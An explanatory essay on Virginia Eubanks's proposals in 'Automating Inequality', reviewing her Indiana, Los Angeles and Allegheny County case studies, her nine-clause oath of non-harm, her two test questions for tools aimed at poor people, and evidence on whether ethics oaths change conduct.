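# Virginia Eubanks's proposals for automated systems: an oath of non-harm, two test questions, and politics before technical fixes

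## The book behind the proposals and the three systems it studied

Virginia Eubanks is an American political scientist and investigative reporter who teaches at the University at Albany. Her book *Automating Inequality* (2018) follows three attempts to automate part of the work of American social services: deciding who qualifies for benefits in Indiana, matching homeless people with housing in Los Angeles, and judging which reports of child abuse to investigate in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. She based the proposals at the end of the book on what she saw in those places.

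Eubanks was a welfare rights organiser for about fifteen years, and the work taught her to start with the people subject to an agency's system. She went to a YWCA hostel in Troy, New York, to build technology resources, assuming that the residents' problem was a lack of computers. Two years in, the women told her that her questions had nothing to do with their lives, she recalls in UVA Data Points' *A Conversation with Virginia Eubanks* (2023). They already dealt with technology in the welfare office, the courts and low-wage jobs. One woman, whom Eubanks calls Dorothy Allen, said a caseworker was tracking her purchases through her benefits card.

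For the book, Eubanks first approached organisations that worked closely with the affected families, then caseworkers, officials and designers. Over three years she conducted 105 interviews, sat in on family court, observed a child abuse hotline and filed requests for public records, according to the book's introduction, which the Milwaukee Independent reprinted. Interviews gathered this way can show what a system does to a family, but they are a poor guide to how often it happens because families who feel wronged are probably the most likely to take part.

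### Indiana

In 2006 Indiana's governor, Mitch Daniels, signed a ten-year, $1.16 billion contract with a group of companies, including IBM, to automate and privatise eligibility decisions for Medicaid (public health insurance for people on low incomes), food stamps and cash aid. Eubanks writes in the Scientific American article *Algorithms Designed to Fight Poverty Can Actually Make It Worse* that Daniels promised to save $500 million in administration and another $500 million by catching fraud and ineligible claims. Until then, a local caseworker had looked after a fixed set of families. Under the new system, about 1,500 state employees moved to regional call centres, where they worked through tasks from a computer queue and calls went to whoever was free. The state steered applicants to online forms, though nearly half of low-income families had no internet access. It had also failed to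 digitise decades of paperwork, so people already on benefits had to send everything in again.

The centres lost 283,000 faxed documents, and one missing document was enough for a refusal. Applicants then got a letter that cited their "failure to cooperate" but didn't list what was missing. Omega Young lost her benefits for "failure to cooperate" in 2008 after she missed an appointment because she was in hospital with ovarian cancer, even though she had phoned to explain. She died on March 1, 2009, and her appeal succeeded the next day, Eubanks says in NPR's *Automating Inequality*.

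In three years the state issued a million denials, 54% more than in the three years before. That count includes people who did not qualify, so the error rate is better evidence. In his review of the book, SIAM News' *Automating Inequality* (2018), the computer scientist Ernest Davis reports that wrong decisions rose from 5.9% in 2006 to 19.4% in 2008, and that most were wrongful refusals. The contract helps to explain the rise, because it set a target for how fast the call centres responded but none for whether they decided correctly. Indiana later alleged in court that workers who fell behind would often recommend refusal to improve their timeliness figures and tell the applicant to appeal. Eubanks (2013) highlighted that allegation on her blog while researching the book. Daniels cancelled the contract in 2009, and the state and IBM fought over it in court for eight years.

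It is unclear how much of this the computers caused. Davis calls the failure "almost entirely organizational", since the technology amounted to a web form and a standard database. Peter Baker goes further in Pacific Standard's *How America Uses Digital Tools to Punish Its Poor* and treats the software as a way to make a cut that Daniels wanted anyway look better. The Indiana case shows little about algorithms, but it is strong evidence of what happens when a state removes caseworkers and pays for speed.

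### Los Angeles

Across the United States, housing help for homeless people used to go to whoever came first, or by something like a lottery, according to Vox's *Homeless people in the US aren't getting the services they need* (2024). In Los Angeles, charities competed for the few free rooms. Eubanks explains in *Automating Inequality* that people in a short crisis often got help suited to the long-term homeless, who got nothing. Coordinated entry was meant to correct this. The United Way charity and the local chamber of commerce launched it in 2013 in the Skid Row neighbourhood, with a promise to house 100 of the most vulnerable people there in 100 days. They also followed the "housing first" principle of giving people a home at once, without requiring them to get sober or find work.

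The process starts with a survey in which an outreach worker or volunteer asks about mental health, drug use, sexual activity and sexual assault, and records the person's social security number and where they can be found at different times of day. A program turns the answers into a vulnerability score of up to 17. People who score 3 or less get no housing help, those between 4 and 7 may get a short-term rent subsidy, and those at 8 or above may get permanent housing with support services. When a unit falls vacant, a second program searches for the person with the greatest need who meets the conditions for that unit. A caseworker then has about three weeks to collect the person's documents, and the city's housing authority interviews the person and approves or rejects them.

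The problem was what people received at the end of the queue. Los Angeles County had 57,794 homeless people in 2017. Since 2014, agencies had surveyed 31,124 people and connected 9,627 of them with housing or a related resource, at a cost of about $1,140 each. In American Scientist's *High-Tech Homelessness* (2018), Eubanks grants that this could easily be called money well spent. But nobody could tell her how many of the 9,627 had received a home, how many had received only a few hundred dollars towards a deposit, and how many were back on the street. Chris Ko, who designed the system, agreed with her that it was "necessary but not sufficient" without permanent money for housing.

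About 21,500 people had given up their most private details and received nothing. The system shared its data with 168 organisations, and the police could get names, addresses and social security numbers with a spoken request and no warrant. Sleeping in a park or leaving belongings on a pavement can bring a fine, an unpaid fine leads to a warrant, and a warrant gives the police a reason to search. Eubanks told Knowledge at Wharton that a stay in jail counted as being housed and could lower a person's score. Baker points out that she offers no case of police misusing the survey answers. The book also doesn't show that the old way was better, and Davis thinks coordinated entry "certainly seems better" than what it replaced.

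### Allegheny County

Allegheny County's child abuse hotline began using the Allegheny Family Screening Tool in August 2016. A team led by the economist Rhema Vaithianathan of Auckland University of Technology built it on a county data warehouse that collects records from jails, probation, mental health services, welfare offices and schools. The tool is a regression model, a formula that weighs about 130 facts by how closely each correlated with certain outcomes in past cases. When a call comes in, the screener questions the caller and judges how serious the allegation is and how safe the child seems. According to CITP's *Automating Inequality*, the screener then runs the tool, which gives a score from 1 to 20, and an intake manager decides whether to investigate. Stephanie Wykstra notes in Issues in Science and Technology's *Let Them Eat Efficiency* that an investigation is mandatory above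 a certain score, though supervisors often overrode that rule. The tool does not determine whether a child is taken from home.

Eubanks objects first to what the tool predicts. Child deaths and near-deaths in the county are too rare to build a model on, so the designers instead had the tool predict whether, within two years, someone would call about the same child again or the child would be placed in foster care. Those outcomes reflect what callers, caseworkers and judges did, which may differ from what happened to the child. People in the county reported black and biracial families three to four times as often as white ones, so a model trained on those calls learns the same disparity.

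She also objects to the data, arguing that the model "confuses parenting while poor with poor parenting". The data warehouse includes parents who use public services but not those who pay privately for a nanny or for addiction treatment. Rebecca Tushnet reports in her review for Jotwell that a quarter of the predictive variables, such as receipt of food stamps, measure poverty directly.

Tushnet also repeats the book's estimate that the tool made 3,600 wrong predictions for the 15,000 reports of 2016. That number means little unless we know how many of those calls the screeners would have misjudged unaided, and Wykstra and Davis both note the lack of such a comparison. Eubanks's one piece of evidence about the screeners is a 2010 study, which found that they sent on 69% of cases involving black and biracial children and 65% of those involving white children, so they added little bias of their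 own. She concludes that a tool that limits their discretion may remove a chance to correct callers' prejudice. But the same figures suggest that the screeners had not been correcting much of it.

### Why the cases get harder

Eubanks told Adler-Bell (2018) in *The High-Tech Poorhouse* that the three cases "ramp up in difficulty". The technology grows more complex, from web forms to matching to prediction, and blame becomes harder to assign. Readers easily condemn the Indiana system, but she did not want to stop there, because they could conclude that honest officials and a competent contractor would have solved the problem. In Los Angeles she found well-meaning people facing an "almost unbearable set of decisions". She considers Allegheny County's tool among the most dangerous systems she has seen, even though she says the county had done everything that progressive critics of algorithms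 ask for. The county brought the community into the design, kept the tool in public hands and published nearly everything about it except the weights of the variables.

Much of the book's conclusion depends on the argument that better design cannot be the whole remedy if a system this careful still burdens poor families. That argument rests mainly on Allegheny County, which has the thinnest record of harm of the three cases, partly because its tool had been running for less than eighteen months when the book came out. Eubanks could document mostly fear there. Parents were afraid that asking for help would raise their score, while the screeners she met, according to Harvard Law School, worried that a child in real danger would get a low score.

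### The digital poorhouse

Eubanks uses the term "digital poorhouse" for the databases, scores and automated rules that sort, watch and deter people who seek public help. The original poorhouse was a public institution that poor people had to enter, and often work in, to receive relief. Boston built the first in America in 1662. Poorhouses became common after the depression of 1819, which put about a quarter of free adult men out of work. In 1821 Josiah Quincy III, who studied the problem for Massachusetts, divided the poor into those who could not work and those who were shirking, and proposed refusing public aid to anyone who stayed outside the poorhouse. New York soon had 55 county poorhouses. In 1857 investigators found that keepers at the one in Troy had shut mentally ill inmates in cells of 4½ by 7 feet for up to six months. Eubanks tells this history in the book's first chapter, *From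 Poorhouse to Database*, and finds in it the habit of asking whether people deserve help before giving it.

The scientific charity movement of the late nineteenth century sorted poor people using case files instead of poorhouses. Josephine Shaw Lowell, one of its leaders in New York, argued in 1884 that even modest aid encouraged idleness unless someone first checked the applicant's morals. Investigators questioned neighbours, shopkeepers and clergy, and casework grew out of their methods. The movement also refused aid to newly freed black Americans and had close ties to eugenics, whose researchers collected family trees meant to prove that poverty was hereditary.

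States began to buy computer systems around 1970 to detect welfare fraud and tighten eligibility. The welfare rights movement had just won a series of Supreme Court cases that gave recipients due process and ended raids on the homes of single mothers. Officials could no longer turn people away on the old grounds, and a recession was squeezing budgets. Eubanks sees the move to computers as a backlash. She reports that almost half of people below the poverty line received cash aid in 1973, 30% a decade later, and under 10% when she wrote.

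The timing alone does not show that computers caused the fall. Legislators and officials were tightening the rules in the same years, and a growing number of poor people would lower the share even if the rolls stayed the same size. Much of the later decline followed the welfare law of 1996, which introduced penalties for offences such as arriving late to an appointment. Eubanks writes in *Automating Inequality* that almost 8.5 million people left the rolls in the following decade. In a counterexample from her own research, Ross Perot's company, Electronic Data Systems, reportedly cleared a backlog of some 150,000 medical claims in Iowa around 1970 by switching off the computer checks and approving them all. Automation made it easy to process people in bulk, but whether they were approved or turned away depended on what the client wanted. Eubanks would probably accept this. New America's *Dismantling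 the Digital Poorhouse* (2018) describes an event at which she said that nothing inherent in the technology makes it harm the poor.

Eubanks draws three proposals from the history and the three cases. Designers of automated systems should take an oath of non-harm, a nine-clause pledge that she prints in the book's conclusion. Anyone judging a tool should ask whether it increases the self-determination and agency of the poor, and whether people would tolerate it if it were aimed at those who are not poor. Finally, the country should change its politics of poverty and guarantee everyone a basic minimum, because she argues that its tools will keep punishing the poor until it does.

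## The oath of non-harm, clause by clause

The oath appears in *Automating Inequality* as the "Oath of Non-Harm for an Age of Big Data". On February 21, 2018, Eubanks posted the same nine clauses on her website as the "Oath of Digital Non-Harm", in reply to data scientists who were drafting a code of ethics for their field.

Bloomberg (2017) had announced that project the previous September, with the data company BrightHive and the volunteer network Data for Democracy. The drafters showed their first version on February 6, 2018, at Bloomberg's Data for Good Exchange in San Francisco. Dozens of people attended and hundreds more watched online, according to Green (2018), in *Community Principles on Ethical Data Sharing*, who helped to write it. DJ Patil, chief data scientist under President Obama, called the event the field's "Constitutional Convention". The day produced 20 principles, and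 the organisers hoped that 100,000 people would sign the final text, as reported in WIRED's *Should Data Scientists Adhere to a Hippocratic Oath?*

Eubanks thought the draft "ambitious, if vague". One principle told data scientists to remove data on race, gender, disability and religion "where possible", to reduce bias. In practice, this conflicts with her own clause, "I will design with history in mind". A model trained on Allegheny County's hotline calls can learn the racial disparity in them from facts that correlate with race, such as neighbourhood, even without a column for race. Removing the column also hides the disparity, because nobody can measure it without recording race. The drafters seem to have partly recognised this, since another of their principles was "Bias will exist. Measure it. Plan for it."

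Data kept to test for bias can also be misused. Partnership on AI (2025), a non-profit that publishes guidelines on collecting demographic data, gives the example of a company that asks job applicants about their gender to test for bias, then uses the answers to target job adverts without the applicants' consent. Designing with history in mind probably means keeping such records but using them only to check the system.

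Eubanks also wants designers to do more than avoid bias. In an online discussion, Davidow, Eubanks and McCorduck's *Virginia Eubanks, Automating Inequality* (2018), she compared "neutral" tools to cars built without gears and then driven in San Francisco. Such cars can't handle the hills, so nobody should be surprised when they crash.

### What the nine clauses require

The title suggests a list of things to avoid, but only three of the nine clauses are plain prohibitions. In the order of the text, designers promise the following:

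1. They will respect people as "experts in their own lives" and share the benefits of their knowledge with them. A designer who meant this would at least explain a score to the family it describes.
2. They will build "bridges for human potential, not barriers" and remove obstacles between people and the resources they need. Indiana did the reverse when it let one missing document justify a refusal.
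3. They will not use their skills to compound the disadvantage that racism, classism, sexism and other kinds of oppression have created. "Compound" sets a low bar, since a tool that leaves the disadvantage as it was would pass.
4. They will design with history in mind. Anyone who ignores four centuries of punishing the poor is "complicit" in harm that was "terribly predictable", so good intentions are no defence.
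5. They will connect databases to meet human needs and not for "ubiquitous surveillance". A county could link welfare and school records to find children who qualify for free meals, for example, but not to watch their parents.
6. They will not collect data "for data's sake" or keep it just because they can. In Los Angeles, the designers would have to justify holding the survey answers of people who received nothing.
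7. They will put informed consent first whenever it conflicts with "design convenience".
8. They will design no system that overturns "an established legal right of the poor".
9. They will remember that their technologies act on human beings rather than on "data points, probabilities, or patterns". This is the hardest clause to apply, because no particular act would break it.

A designer who turned down every harmful project and did nothing else would still break the promises to share knowledge and remove obstacles. Eubanks wants governments, for example, to look for people who qualify for unemployment benefits but haven't applied, and enrol them. At *Policing Insecurity* (2022), an event that Paul Henman hosted at the University of Queensland, she said that only 26% of Americans who lost their jobs in 2018 applied for these benefits, though some of the others may not have qualified. The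 quickest way to find eligible people who haven't applied would be to search records that people handed over for other purposes. That would be hard to reconcile with the promise about consent, and the oath does not settle which duty comes first.

### Legal rights and the case of Dreama Richardson

The clause on legal rights rests on three U.S. Supreme Court cases that the welfare rights movement won. *King v. Smith* (1968) struck down a rule that treated a mother's sexual partner as financially responsible for her children, which had given caseworkers a reason to search her home at night. *Shapiro v. Thompson* (1969) ended waiting periods for people who had recently moved from another state. Under *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), an agency must hold a hearing before it ends someone's welfare benefits. It must give "timely and adequate notice" with its reasons and let the recipient question witnesses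 and present evidence. Recipients may bring a lawyer, but the state does not have to provide one.

Eubanks told the Queensland audience how little the last of these rights helped Dreama Richardson, a 72-year-old woman in Illinois who lived on Social Security. In September 2018 the state wrote that it had overpaid her $2,500 in cash aid and $1,632 in food stamps over ten months in 1988 and 1989, because she had not declared her teenage daughter's wages from Taco Bell. If she did not pay within 60 days, the state would refer the debt to the Treasury Offset Program, which could take the money out of her Social Security cheque. Her daughter, Star, had not lived with her in those years. Star found a lawyer who worked for free, and her former husband signed an affidavit that she had been living with him.

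The state brought no evidence to the hearing because it had no paperwork from that far back, but it still won. The hearing officer ruled that Richardson should have appealed within 90 days of the original decision in 1989, so it was too late to ask whether she owed the money. Richardson said she had never seen a notice. The state relied on a record in its system dated October 5, 1989.

Eubanks objects that a database entry does not show that anyone made a serious effort to reach Richardson, let alone that she got the letter. This matters for other families too because, she says, legal aid lawyers usually win by showing that the client wasn't notified. The Pro Bono Desk Manual's *5.8.3 Overpayment Collections* supports her. It advises volunteer lawyers that an agency denies clients due process if, through no fault of their own, they never got the original notice and so had no chance to contest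 the debt in time.

No designer clearly broke the oath here. *Goldberg* concerned ending current aid, while Illinois was collecting an old debt. Congress had made this possible in 2008 by using a farm bill to remove the ten-year limit on collecting such debts by offset, according to Consumerist's *Federal Government Takes Taxpayers' Refunds To Cover Decades-Old Overpayments* (2014). A hearing officer, not a programmer, accepted the database entry as notice. Software did not overturn *Goldberg* either, and NCLEJ, the legal group that won the case, still calls it "a major tool" in its litigation.

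"Overturns" is too narrow for the harm Eubanks reports, in which people keep the right in law but can no longer use it. A better clause would forbid designers from weakening a right in practice. Designers could then insist, for instance, that the system never send a debt to the Treasury unless the file holds proof of delivery and the original calculation.

During the pandemic, California's unemployment agency hired a company called Pondera to check 10 million claims for fraud. Pondera's software flagged 1.1 million claims, and by Eubanks's account the agency stopped paying all of the flagged claims without notice. About 600,000 of them later turned out to be legitimate. A designer who had taken the oath could have refused to let a flag stop a payment before the claimant had a chance to answer.

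### Consent when refusal means getting nothing

Eubanks has questioned her own clause about informed consent. At *Policing Insecurity* she asked whether consent can mean anything in a welfare system when the choice is to "give up all of your information and maybe get benefits" or to get nothing. A family that refuses and doesn't have enough food may also face a child protection investigation.

If consent of that kind does not count, a strict reading of the clause rules out nearly all data collection for means-tested benefits. A means test requires asking about income and assets, and the agency denies benefits to people who will not answer. A universal floor would remove the need to ask, and Eubanks would welcome that. But a designer who starts work on a food stamp system next month cannot create that floor, and turning down the job would not help anyone get food.

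The clause makes more sense if read more narrowly, so that the agency may ask for whatever the eligibility rules require but needs consent for anything else. People could refuse that consent without losing their claim. The clause puts consent ahead of "design convenience", and an income check is a legal condition of the benefit rather than a convenience. Eubanks supported a similar limit in Queensland, where she backed rules that would restrict agencies to the minimum data "essential to the practice at hand".

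Even under this reading, Los Angeles could not have made such wide sharing of survey answers a condition of joining the queue for housing, and Allegheny County could not use records of parents' addiction treatment to score them. This reading also causes a problem in child protection, because an agency cannot wait for permission from a parent it suspects of abuse, and the oath contains no exception for such cases.

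### A promise without a penalty

Rishiraj Pravahan, a data scientist at AT&T, told WIRED that he and a colleague once declined to work on a project with a company they thought unethical. AT&T respected their wishes and had other people do the work. Pravahan still supported an ethics pledge, but his story shows that one employee's promise may change little. Schaun Wheeler, a data scientist at a marketing company, was more sceptical. He thought no one would disagree with the pledge's principles, but the field had nobody with the authority to enforce them.

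Medicine differs on both counts, since doctors answer to a professional body and patients usually have some idea who harmed them. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2022) points out that people harmed by a data system may not know that anything happened, let alone whom to blame. The title of an interview with the mathematician Cathy O'Neil, *To work for society, data scientists need a hippocratic oath with teeth*, shows that she wanted the promise to have some force. Others fear that a weak code is worse than none because companies can hide behind it. *Who Speaks for Ethics?* (2025), a survey of 217 software practitioners, cites research that codes often give little practical guidance and leave room for "ethics-washing".

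Eubanks concedes much of this. She told Adler-Bell that it was "a little bit silly" to have an oath in the book, and reduced it to two questions. In the discussion with Davidow and colleagues, she wrote that intent matters much less than impact, and that safeguards should not "require good intentions by individual designers or policy-makers". An oath depends on those intentions. She seems to regard the oath as a stopgap for designers, since agencies will keep building these systems while the country argues about poverty.

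That is still a reasonable use for it. A written promise gives employees a reason beyond personal taste to refuse, and a company can't replace a whole team that refuses as easily as it can replace two people. Patil wanted workers to feel able to say "Hold on, this isn't right", and he hoped the code would push lawmakers to set firmer limits.

Eubanks thinks that working data scientists should lead the writing of the ethics code, but that the people whom the most punitive systems target should inform it. She later told O'Carroll, in *Automating Inequality, with Virginia Eubanks*, that policymakers should "rethink who the experts are" and involve caseworkers, parents and children. Data for Democracy's *Code of Ethics* project, by contrast, promised a code "by data scientists, for data scientists". Who takes part affects what goes into the text. The seven topics Green lists in the San Francisco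 draft include bias, privacy and transparency but not the legal rights of people on benefits, which someone who had been through a hearing like Richardson's would probably have raised.

The reply also depends on large numbers of people signing. An oath for operations research, the mathematics of planning and logistics, appeared in 2002 and had only 75 signatures by 2009, according to *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026). The primer calls an oath for mathematicians "necessary, but not sufficient". It also suggests that doctors may swear their oath because they are already ethical, rather than become ethical by swearing it.

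### Whether oaths and codes change conduct

The nearest evidence comes from other codes and oaths, and most of it is discouraging. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested the code of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society. They gave 63 students and 105 professional developers 11 dilemmas, on matters such as how much user data to collect. About half the participants read that their imaginary employer's culture rested on the ACM code, and saw a short version of it. The rest read only that the company had strong ethical standards. The code made no statistically significant difference to any answer, among students or professionals. The groups were small, the choices were hypothetical and the control group had also been reminded of ethics, so the experiment could have missed a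 modest effect.

One result favours Eubanks's clause on history. Nineteen students mentioned the Volkswagen scandal, in which the company programmed diesel cars to cheat in emissions tests, and none of them would have written similar software. Students who did not mention it were more willing (p = 0.013). Students who follow the news may just be more careful people, but the result suggests that a designer may learn more from a known disaster than from a principle.

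Swearing an oath is a stronger commitment than reading a code. Dutch law requires everyone who works in finance to take a "banker's oath", backed by disciplinary rules. Weitzel and Kirchler (2022), in *The Banker's Oath And Financial Advice*, sent auditors to 201 financial advisers with a request that created a conflict of interest. Advisers were less likely to put the bank first when the auditor mentioned the oath directly. Indirect reminders did not work, and without any reminder nearly half of the advice was against the customer's interest, according to the study's 2021 slides. The study measured the effect of a reminder, not of the oath itself, but the baseline is poor for a profession whose oath has legal force. The auditors also gave the reminder in person, which a parent in Allegheny County cannot do because they never meet the people who chose the model's variables.

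Laboratory studies of honesty oaths give a little more reason for hope. In *Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?*, offering people a truth-telling oath cut dishonest messages in a game from 56% to 41%, though the evidence was statistically weak (p = 0.070). *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* found a much smaller effect across several studies, about an eighth of a standard deviation, and in one of them the oath made people more dishonest. An oath can do less to change the behavior of the designers Eubanks met in Los Angeles and Allegheny County, because they believed they were helping, while people who lie in a game know they are lying.

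Software developers could also write Eubanks's clauses into the standing instructions they now give AI coding agents, which would process them far more often than a person rereads an oath. *Ethics by Configuration* (2026) examined 40,079 files of such instructions and found statements related to ethics in 39.4% of them, but the rules mainly concerned the development team, for example by making the agent stop for human approval. A close reading of 702 passages found no instruction about discrimination. To add Eubanks's clauses, someone would first have to think of the people outside the team.

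*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) proposes placing fiduciary duties, the kind a trustee owes a beneficiary, on the organisations that develop AI. A company could not escape these duties by reassigning a reluctant employee, as AT&T did. The paper warns that developers might claim to comply without addressing the conflict between profit and users' welfare. For public benefits, a similar duty would have to cover the agency as well as its contractor. In Indiana, it would have applied to the officials and executives behind the contract.

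## Two questions to ask of any tool aimed at poor people

Eubanks's two questions are shorter than the oath and much stricter. The study guide SuperSummary quotes them from page 212 of her book. The self-determination question is "Does the tool increase the self-determination and agency of the poor?", and the toleration question is "Would the tool be tolerated if it was targeted at non-poor people?" She told Adler-Bell in an interview for the magazine *Jacobin* that a designer who answers "no" to either should not build the tool. A tool that leaves poor people no better or worse off would satisfy the oath's clause on compounding disadvantage but fail the self-determination question.

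In the *Jacobin* interview she worded the toleration question as "would you be able to do it?" to anyone but poor and working people, which is a different test. Toleration depends on how people react to a tool they know about, while ability also depends on the law, the data available and whether anyone notices. At Henman and Eubanks's event in Queensland, she described CLEAR, a Thomson Reuters database of people's contact details, criminal records and family history. A class action accuses the company of passing such details to strangers without people's knowledge. The company was able to do this, but the lawsuit suggests that people who find out do not tolerate it. The book's wording is better, since a tool shouldn't pass the test just because its targets have never heard of it.

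### Self-determination instead of privacy

Eubanks prefers to talk about self-determination because the people she interviewed rarely brought up privacy first. They resent intrusion, she told Adler-Bell, but "it's not even the fifth thing they talk about". They want to decide for themselves how to raise their children, how to spend their money and where to live.

A tool can protect people's privacy and still leave them with no say. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes a child protection score in Colorado whose designers kept all the processing on state servers to protect families' data. That made leaks less likely, but it gave parents no more control over whether an investigator visited. People can also gain self-determination by giving up some privacy, as when a mother shows an agency her payslips to get food stamps for her family. The self-determination question takes that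 gain into account, which a privacy test does not.

### The argument behind the toleration question

The toleration question condenses an argument:

1. If people with the power to refuse a practice would refuse it, that is evidence that the practice is unacceptable.
2. People who are not poor would refuse this tool.
3. So an agency can use it on poor people only because they are too weak to refuse.

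The conclusion also assumes that poor people would refuse if they could. A homeowner would find the Los Angeles housing survey outrageous, but a homeless person might gladly answer it for a real chance of a flat. Eubanks would probably reply that this need for housing is the weakness she means. She told Knowledge at Wharton that agencies test these tools where people already expect to trade one human right, such as privacy, for another, such as food or housing.

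The first premise also has exceptions. A rich father who beats his son would refuse an investigation, but his refusal is no evidence of whether investigations are acceptable, because he would be protecting himself and leaving his son in danger. Refusal is better evidence when the practice mainly burdens the person refusing.

The question resembles a thought experiment by the philosopher John Rawls, in which people choose the rules of a society without knowing their own place in it. The two can give opposite answers, because someone who might turn out to be an abused child could accept a risk score that a well-off parent would reject. Eubanks relies on the reactions of people who already know their place. We can observe some of those reactions, unlike those of Rawls's imaginary choosers, but self-interest influences them.

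### Three tools put to the test

The Allegheny Family Screening Tool's score does not increase parents' power to decide. It goes to the call screener, and the county does not share it beyond call screening, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*. Parents never see the score, so they have little chance to dispute it.

The tool probably fails the toleration question too, because it draws on records of public services and misses parents who pay privately. Erin Dalton, who ran the county's data analysis, told Eubanks, "We definitely oversample the poor." Dalton thought the data could still help protect children. Suppose the county asked private insurers for the treatment records of everyone with a child, so that it could score them too. Well-off parents would almost certainly object, and few officials would dare to propose it.

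Pennsylvania requires the county to investigate every allegation that meets the state's definition of abuse, whatever the tool's score, so the tool affects only the remaining calls, which mostly allege neglect. *Algorithms, Humans, and Racial Disparities in Child Protection Systems* (Rittenhouse, Putnam-Hornstein and Vaithianathan, 2026) found that 29% of those calls alleged inadequate physical care and 11% a missing or inadequate home. Money can often fix such problems, which supports Eubanks's view that neglect is hard to tell from poverty. But 22% alleged that a caregiver was abusing drugs or alcohol.

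The self-determination question is harder to apply than it looks. Eubanks told Adler-Bell that the state should step in when caregivers do awful things to children, but a literal reading of the question would forbid every child protection tool, even a paper checklist, because each helps the state overrule some parents. "The poor" also includes the child, whose interests may conflict with the parents'. And an "increase" has to be measured against something. If the score spares a mother an investigation that a screener would otherwise have ordered, she has more control over her life than she would have had without it.

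**Tracking home care workers in Arkansas.** A federal law from late in President Obama's second term requires states to verify home care that Medicaid pays for. Workers usually log their visits in a phone app, which records when and where each shift starts and ends and which tasks they did. Arkansas began introducing its system in April 2021, under threat of losing some federal money, and Eubanks visited six weeks later. The app sets a boundary, called a geofence, around the client's home and flags a worker as non-compliant if she clocks in or out beyond it.

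In Greenbrier, Eubanks met Kevin Hoover, who is disabled, and his partner, Melissa Harvill. Medicaid pays Harvill for six to eight hours of his care a day. She used to take him to therapy, the shops and friends' houses during paid hours. They joked that they now lived inside an invisible dog fence for humans. Another client, Dante Walker, paid his care worker more than $1,000 of his own money when the new system delayed her wages.

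In 2020 the National Council on Independent Living surveyed clients and care providers in 36 states. A third of respondents said they stayed at home more for fear that the geofence would flag a visit as fraud or cost the worker pay. The survey came before the Arkansas system, and people who disliked the apps were probably more likely to respond, but the finding matches what Eubanks heard in Arkansas. The state replied that the alerts were "simply informational" and did not mean that time away from home would go unpaid, but after weeks of late wages, few people would want to take that risk.

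This tool clearly fails the self-determination question, because it discourages disabled people from leaving home. Someone who pays a carer privately can agree to start the shift at a café, and would be unlikely to accept the state drawing a boundary around their house. Many better-off people do accept apps that record working hours, so a version without location tracking might pass the other question. Arkansas says that federal law requires it to record location.

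**Finding benefits with mRelief.** People answer ten questions by text message or online form, and mRelief tells them whether they seem to qualify for help and how to apply. At an event New America reported on, its director, Rose Afriyie, said many people never apply because they have heard how difficult it is. The person starts the process and stays anonymous, and a "yes" commits her to nothing. Better-off people would be unlikely to object to a similar service for tax credits, so mRelief passes the toleration question. It also gives her a choice she may not have known she had, so it passes the self-determination question as long as its answers are right. A wrong "no" could discourage someone from applying for a benefit she is entitled to.

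### Where the questions give poor answers

Credit scoring could pass the toleration question when it shouldn't. Lenders score most American adults, and better-off people put up with it partly because a good score gets them cheaper loans. The same system can stop a poor person from renting a flat. But the argument is only that refusal counts against a practice, not that acceptance by people who benefit makes it fair to people who lose. The self-determination question is needed to identify such cases.

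Some tools have no counterpart for people with money. Nobody scores homeowners by how badly they need a home, so coordinated entry has to be compared with something else, such as the waiting list for liver transplants. Doctors rank patients on that list by how likely they are to die without a transplant, and rich patients accept this. By that comparison, ranking homeless people by vulnerability is tolerable. But patients would not accept a hospital that gave their answers to any police officer who asked, as the Los Angeles system could. Asking about each part of a tool separately is therefore better, because otherwise the choice of comparison will decide the result.

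It is also hard to know what people would tolerate, because they may react differently to a real tool than to a description of it, and they get used to tools over time. Eubanks warned on the Wharton programme that tools tested in "low-rights environments" later spread to middle-class programmes such as Social Security and Medicare. If she is right, a tool that fails the test today could pass it in ten years without having improved. A county could get better evidence by formally proposing to collect the same data on everyone and seeing who objects.

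### Better or worse than a person alone?

Stephanie Wykstra raises the most serious objection in her review for Issues in Science and Technology. She asks whether Eubanks could ever be satisfied that the Allegheny tool is fairer and more accurate than human judgment alone, and finds no clear answer in the book. Eubanks's two questions don't cover how many children get hurt or how many families face a needless investigation, so a tool could do well on both measures and still fail her test.

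The county made a version of this argument before the book came out. In its *Response to Ethical Analysis* (2017), the Allegheny County Department of Human Services agreed with the two ethicists it had consulted that not using a more accurate tool would itself raise ethical problems. On January 31, 2018, the county published a reply accusing Eubanks of "numerous inaccuracies". It disputed that the tool targeted poor families and that a high score automatically triggered an investigation.

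Eubanks (2018) answered that an investigation is automatic if it goes ahead unless a supervisor stops it. By her reading of the county's own figures, receiving public services raised the score of 55% of families, and staff dismissed 30% of the cases that the tool rated most dangerous. She took the 30% as a sign of a high error rate, but the supervisors may have been wrong rather than the tool. The county says that before the tool, staff dismissed 27% of the highest-risk cases and investigated 48% of the lowest-risk ones. If the 27% and the 30% count the same kind of case, the mandatory rule at first did little to stop staff from dismissing such calls. "Risk" here probably means the model's own score, in which case the earlier figures show that staff disagreed with the model, not that the model was right.

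Separately, the book's estimate that the tool is wrong on 24% of reports appears to be based on a misread statistic. The reviewer in Street Roots likewise wrote that the tool was 76% accurate and so wrong one time in four. The 76% appears to be the area under the curve (AUC), which here is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen child who has the bad outcome above a randomly chosen child who does not. The AUC doesn't measure how many predictions are wrong, because that depends on where the county draws the line between high and low risk.

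Rittenhouse and colleagues studied 79,725 calls from 2010 to 2019 in which screeners could choose whether to investigate. Before the tool, screeners were 11 percentage points more likely to investigate a call that involved a black child than one that involved only white children. Part of that gap reflected differences in risk, but a 6-point gap remained between calls with the same score. This weakens Eubanks's case for leaving screeners alone, which rested on a 2010 study that found a gap of only 4 points. After screeners began using the tool, the 11-point gap shrank by 3.3 points. The gap in how often children entered foster care within three months shrank by 1.7 points, or about half.

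A before-and-after study cannot rule out that something else changed in 2016. For foster care, the researchers partly dealt with this by comparing these calls with the abuse reports that the county must always investigate. Two of the three researchers helped build the tool. The researchers report that missed cases and needless investigations fell for both black and white children. But they define a missed case by whether a court later removed the child, which is the kind of measure Eubanks objects to.

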